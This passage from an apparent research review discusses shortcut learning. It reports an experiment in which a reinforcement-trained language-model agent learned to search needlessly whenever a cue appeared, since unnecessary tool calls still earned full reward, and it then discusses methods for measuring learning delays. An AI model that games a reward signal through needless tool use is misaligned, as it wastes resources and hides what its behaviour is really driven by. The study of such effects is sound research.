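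Agreement here is the fraction of cue-containing training questions that were paired with search. After training, the researchers gave the agent mathematics problems with and without the cue and compared how often it searched. The table shows how many percentage points the cue added to the search rate on two sets of problems.

| Agreement | DeepMath (harder problems) | GSM8K (school problems) |
|---|---|---|
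| 1.0 | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 0.9 | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 0.8 | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The effect almost disappears between 0.8 and 0.7, and Yang and colleagues suggest a threshold. The Boolean tasks also show a steep rise near 0.8, but the experiments measure nearly opposite things. Before training, the agent searched on fewer than 1 percent of the mathematics problems, so it already had the correct behavior. A delay in learning the core feature therefore could not occur, and the table shows how much the agent learned to rely on the cue during training.

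Exceptions also have a different effect here than in supervised training, where an exception that the network gets wrong has a residual near 1 and produces a large gradient against the cue. An agent that searches needlessly on a mathematics problem can ignore the search results, give the right answer and still receive the full reward. When the researchers added a penalty for each search that a second language model judged unnecessary, the effect of the cue almost disappeared, although its agreement was still perfect.

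Agreement between cue and tool was not enough to create the habit. Adding code-like cues to the mathematics problems caused little unnecessary use of Python on factual questions. During training, the agent had improved at the factual questions but hardly at the mathematics, and the researchers suspect that it links a cue only to a tool it has learned to use well. The cue's meaning also mattered, since code-like cues added to factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points.

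Each run lasted 30 steps of 64 questions, or about two passes through the data. The researchers trained only one agent per setting. A longer run might move the apparent threshold or remove it.

### Measuring a scaling law on real data

The studies differ in what they could contribute to a law for T(ε):

| Study | What varied | What it recorded | Distinct exceptions or minority examples |
|---|---|---|---|
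| Qiu and colleagues, Dominoes | Agreement, cue and starting weights | Curves during training | About 500 at p = 0.95 |
| Bachoc and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Size of a rare class, with no cue | Training time | 50 to 4,000 |
| Truong and Truong | Agreement | Accuracy after 200 epochs | 0 to 25,000 |
| Shinoda and colleagues | Share of exceptions | Final scores | 0 to 5,000 |
| Yang and colleagues | Agreement | Behavior after 30 steps | About 100 at p = 0.8, if 500 questions carry the cue |

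Final results can show that stronger agreement does harm within a given amount of training, but they can't show how the delay grows with p. If a network needs 20 epochs to learn the core feature without the correlation, and the delay factor is exactly 1/(4p(1 − p)), it needs about 105 epochs at p = 0.95 and 505 at p = 0.99. After 200 epochs, it has learned the feature at p = 0.95 but not at p = 0.99. These results would suggest a threshold between the two values, although the delay grows smoothly. A delay that grows logarithmically could produce the same results in a shorter run.

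Recording learning times would solve only part of the problem, because ordinary datasets contain too few exceptions when ε is very small. At ε = 0.1 percent, CIFAR-10's training set would contain about 50 exceptions. A dataset would need a million images to contain 1,000 at that share, and ten million at 0.01 percent.

With artificial cues, a researcher can avoid this problem by redrawing the border or the handwritten digit each time an image appears, so that every image has a small chance of being an exception in every epoch. At ε = 0.1 percent, about a tenth of the images would be exceptions at least once in 100 epochs, so the network could not fit just a small, fixed set of exceptions. It could still memorize whole images, so it would have to be tested on new ones.

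The accuracy threshold for counting the core feature as learned must also be one the network can reach. A workable threshold is a fixed fraction, such as 90 percent, of the conflict accuracy that the same network reaches without the correlation. With random starting weights and four or five values of ε between 10 and 0.1 percent, such an experiment could show whether learning time grows as 1/ε or as log(1/ε). Over that range, the time would increase a hundredfold in the first case and threefold in the second.
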